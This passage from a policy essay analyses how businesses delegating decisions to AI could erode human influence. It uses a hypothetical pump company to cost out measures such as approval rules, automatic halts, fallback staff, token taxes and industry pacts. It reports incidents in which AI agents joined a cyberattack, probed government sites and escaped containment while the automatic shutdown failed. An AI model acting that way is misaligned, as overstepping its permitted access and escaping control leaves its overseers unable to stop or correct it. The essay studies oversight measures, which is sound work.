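In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These decisions support Jedlička's view that large institutions can refuse a technology. They were relatively easy to make, because a school district doesn't go out of business if its pupils write essays more slowly than pupils elsewhere. The bans don't limit the delegation of economic decisions, though they might help indirectly if pupils learn skills they later need to check a machine's work.

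Several states have passed laws regulating the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to the website TensorFeed. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, which must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at \$1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning \$500 million or more. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

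These laws regulate AI developers, so the pump company could hand over every purchasing decision to a model that complied with all of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. The pump company hasn't lost control as that law's code of practice defines it, and no developer would have to report that the company can't order parts without its model.

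OpenAI itself stopped some of its work twice. After its agents took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the security work caused "great cost and delays" and that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in August. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model got out of a restricted environment, and it expected to have to do so again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

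In these cases, people noticed a problem and acted on it despite strong commercial reasons to continue. But they were responding to break-ins and other unauthorised actions. Customers could keep delegating decisions to models already on sale, although a longer pause would have delayed better ones.

The screenwriters came closest to resisting the handover, because they wanted limits on what employers could do with AI. Their bargaining power depended on the studios needing writers, which is the kind of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose. So people in 2026 reacted quickly to dramatic events and to harms they could see. There is much less sign that they reacted against businesses delegating ordinary decisions to AI, which has produced no comparable event.

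### What each measure would cost

Governments and companies could try to break the feedback loops directly. Competition could weaken every measure in the table, though to different degrees.

| Measure | Loop it would break | Who must act | Main cost | How competition could erode it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of human influence | Delegation grows unnoticed | Statistical offices, large companies | Reporting, loss of business secrets | Companies record machine decisions as human ones |
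| Required human approval | Companies cut review because rivals do | Legislatures, regulators | More staff, slower decisions | Staff approve without reading, or work moves abroad |
| Automatic halts | Errors grow faster than people react | AI developers, companies that use AI | Interruptions, false alarms | Companies set the trigger too high |
| Liability | Companies leave losses to others | Legislatures, courts, insurers | Insurance, more checking | Foreign rivals sell cheaper, unchecked work |
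| Token taxes | Public revenue falls with wages | Finance ministries, cloud companies | Dearer AI services | Companies run their own models or demand exemptions |
| Human skills and fallback capacity | Going back gets harder every year | Companies, schools, regulators | Duplicate staff and training | Rivals drop the reserve and cut prices |
| Agreements among competitors | Each company delegates because the others do | Companies, with official permission | Slower progress, risk of cartels | Members cheat, or outsiders take their customers |

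Liability would leave out a country's lost ability to change course, and the other measures have more specific weaknesses.

### Counting decisions and approving them

Kulveit and colleagues also want statistics on how much AI systems spend without supervision and on AI's role in lobbying. They suggest tracking how complex laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. For the economic handover, the most useful of these measures is probably unsupervised spending, because the figure could be taken straight from a company's payment records. Companies might still keep it low by having someone click "approve" on every payment.

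A law requiring human approval would have to prevent this kind of rubber-stamping. If the pump company's system places 2,000 orders a day and a buyer needs twelve minutes to consider each one, the company needs 50 buyers. At \$60,000 each, they cost \$3 million a year. If the company's annual sales are \$100 million, that cancels out the three per cent it could save by automating its purchasing.

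The company would therefore be tempted to break the law. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught each year, an annual fine would have to exceed \$12 million to deter it. One buyer could handle forty contracts a day, so a narrower law, requiring approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a ten-year agreement with a foundry, would be easier to enforce. The company would keep most of its savings, but someone would still have to recognise when thousands of small orders added up to a dangerous dependence on one flood plain.

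Kulveit and his co-authors also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Legislatures could do this more easily now, before many companies or investors have an interest in opposing it. But they expect limits on AI's influence in general to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the greater the incentive to get round it.

### Company rules and fast stops

AI companies can build some limits into their models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which is due to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company asked for comments on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The code ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail at the task if it can only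 succeed by working around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

A purchasing system that followed this code would let an order lapse if it couldn't get a required approval. That would guard against systems exceeding their authority. But the directors could still tell it to place every order without approval, and it would be respecting human control by obeying. The rule's main drawback is that some work goes unfinished, and customers may prefer a rival's model that finishes it.

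In September, an OpenAI research model escaped containment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that it could stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

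The total delay was therefore up to 168 minutes. If the new system had worked, and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a halt at once, the delay would have been less than 19 minutes, nearly all of it from noticing the problem. People might also need time to decide. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

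This is a large improvement, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. The company had little to spare in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its \$200 ChatGPT plan to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Rivals may also decide that they don't need to stop. Around the time of the August announcement, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

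The 35-second halt works because OpenAI owns the computers, employs the people who give the order and can postpone the research. Nobody has comparable authority over an economy where thousands of companies use different systems. Even if one developer could switch off a model for all its customers in 35 seconds, those customers would have to manage without it.

### Living without the system

People can stop a system if they have a working switch and a reason to use it, but to manage without it they also need staff who can do the work, suppliers who will deal with them, and enough stock to last until the staff are ready. After the 2010 trading pause in Chicago, traders could reassess prices and carry on. The pump company could not do the same because it no longer employs any buyers who could take over from its system.

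Suppose the company has enough parts for five days and needs 21 days to set up manual purchasing. If it switches off its system, production stops for 16 days. At a loss of \$250,000 a day, the stoppage costs \$4 million, most of the company's annual profit of \$5 million. Being able to turn the system off faster would make almost no difference to this figure. The directors will probably keep using a system they distrust unless they are sure it is doing more than \$4 million of damage.

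They could avoid the interruption by keeping 20 trained buyers in reserve, which would cost \$1.2 million a year. For the company alone, this makes financial sense only if the chance of a shutdown in any year is above 30 per cent. If the directors expect one every ten years, they won't keep a reserve, especially if their rivals don't have one either. But this calculation leaves out the towns that can't repair their waterworks while the company is closed, and the possibility that every pump manufacturer uses the same model and has to stop on the same day.

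This is a reason for governments to require fallback capacity, at least in industries that supply food, water, power and medicine. It would apply to all domestic companies, so none could gain an advantage by dropping the reserve. Foreign rivals still could, unless the government applied the same rule to imports. Regulators would also have to test the reserve, because 20 people who never place an order will gradually forget how.

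Governments need their own reserves of money and experts. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a government that keeps moving both to whatever crisis is most visible. Specialists in slower problems leave, and the government relies more on AI. Once its human expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than officials are willing to spend. In Sahoo's simulations, this process takes 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. Standard remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, extend it to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. It can happen without malicious AI or a sudden jump in AI ability.

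The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't come from observations of real governments. The extra years could also be very valuable if people used them to develop better remedies. Sahoo proposes funding long-term work through budgets that only a supermajority could change, and requiring people to deliberate over some major decisions even when a machine would decide faster. The requirement is deliberately slow because people keep the skill of governing only if they use it. A government that feared falling behind another country would be tempted to suspend both rules.

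### Taxing the use of AI

A tax could make delegation less attractive or replace the revenue that governments lose as wages fall. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of the tokens that a model processes. The government would charge it where the customer is, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres to a low-tax country.

Governments would have to know how many tokens each developer had sold. Irwin and his co-authors want cloud companies, whose computers run many models, to check the developers' figures against their own records. If that failed, the tax office could assume a standard number of tokens for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that the first two methods are still unsolved problems, so for now the tax would depend on inspections, the most intrusive method.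 A company could also avoid the cloud by running an open model on its own machines, so they suggest an international register of advanced chips to detect this.

The tax would probably do little to slow the handover, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. Businesses that use AI to make something else, such as the pump company, would be exempt. In the earlier example, a buyer costs \$60,000 a year and the software that replaces her costs \$55,000. Without the exemption, if the whole price is for tokens and the developer passes on a 10 per cent tax, the software would cost \$60,500. The buyer would then keep her job, but only until the price of the software fell by a few per cent.

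The proposal is therefore much better suited to raising revenue than to limiting delegation. It might give governments a small incentive to stay interested in their citizens, because the revenue would depend on people having money to spend. That incentive would be weak if most of their money came from the government.

Competition between countries is another obstacle. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues think it could oppose a token tax too. They suggest a group of countries act together, as the European Union did when it passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. They also want legislatures to pass the tax early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

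### Agreements among competitors

If each company delegates only because its rivals do, the obvious answer is for all of them to agree to stop. In 2021, Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle to such an agreement, and AI companies encountered this obstacle in 2026. In July of that year, senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a signed statement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

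Six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require gives subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but the employees' statement said competition made that very difficult. Amodei had written that the companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

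The plaintiffs' concern has some merit, because companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI can also use the discussion to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals. Pump manufacturers who agreed to keep human buyers would face a similar suspicion, since the agreement would raise their costs and probably their prices. A legislature could avoid the problem by imposing the rule itself, after a public debate in which customers and workers had a say.

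The AI companies' proposal also concerned the pace of development, so it would have left their customers free to delegate as much to AI as they liked. A slower pace could still give regulators, schools and companies more time to prepare.

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from agreeing with one another, but they face competitive pressure too. Condon reported that in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate safety efforts. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.
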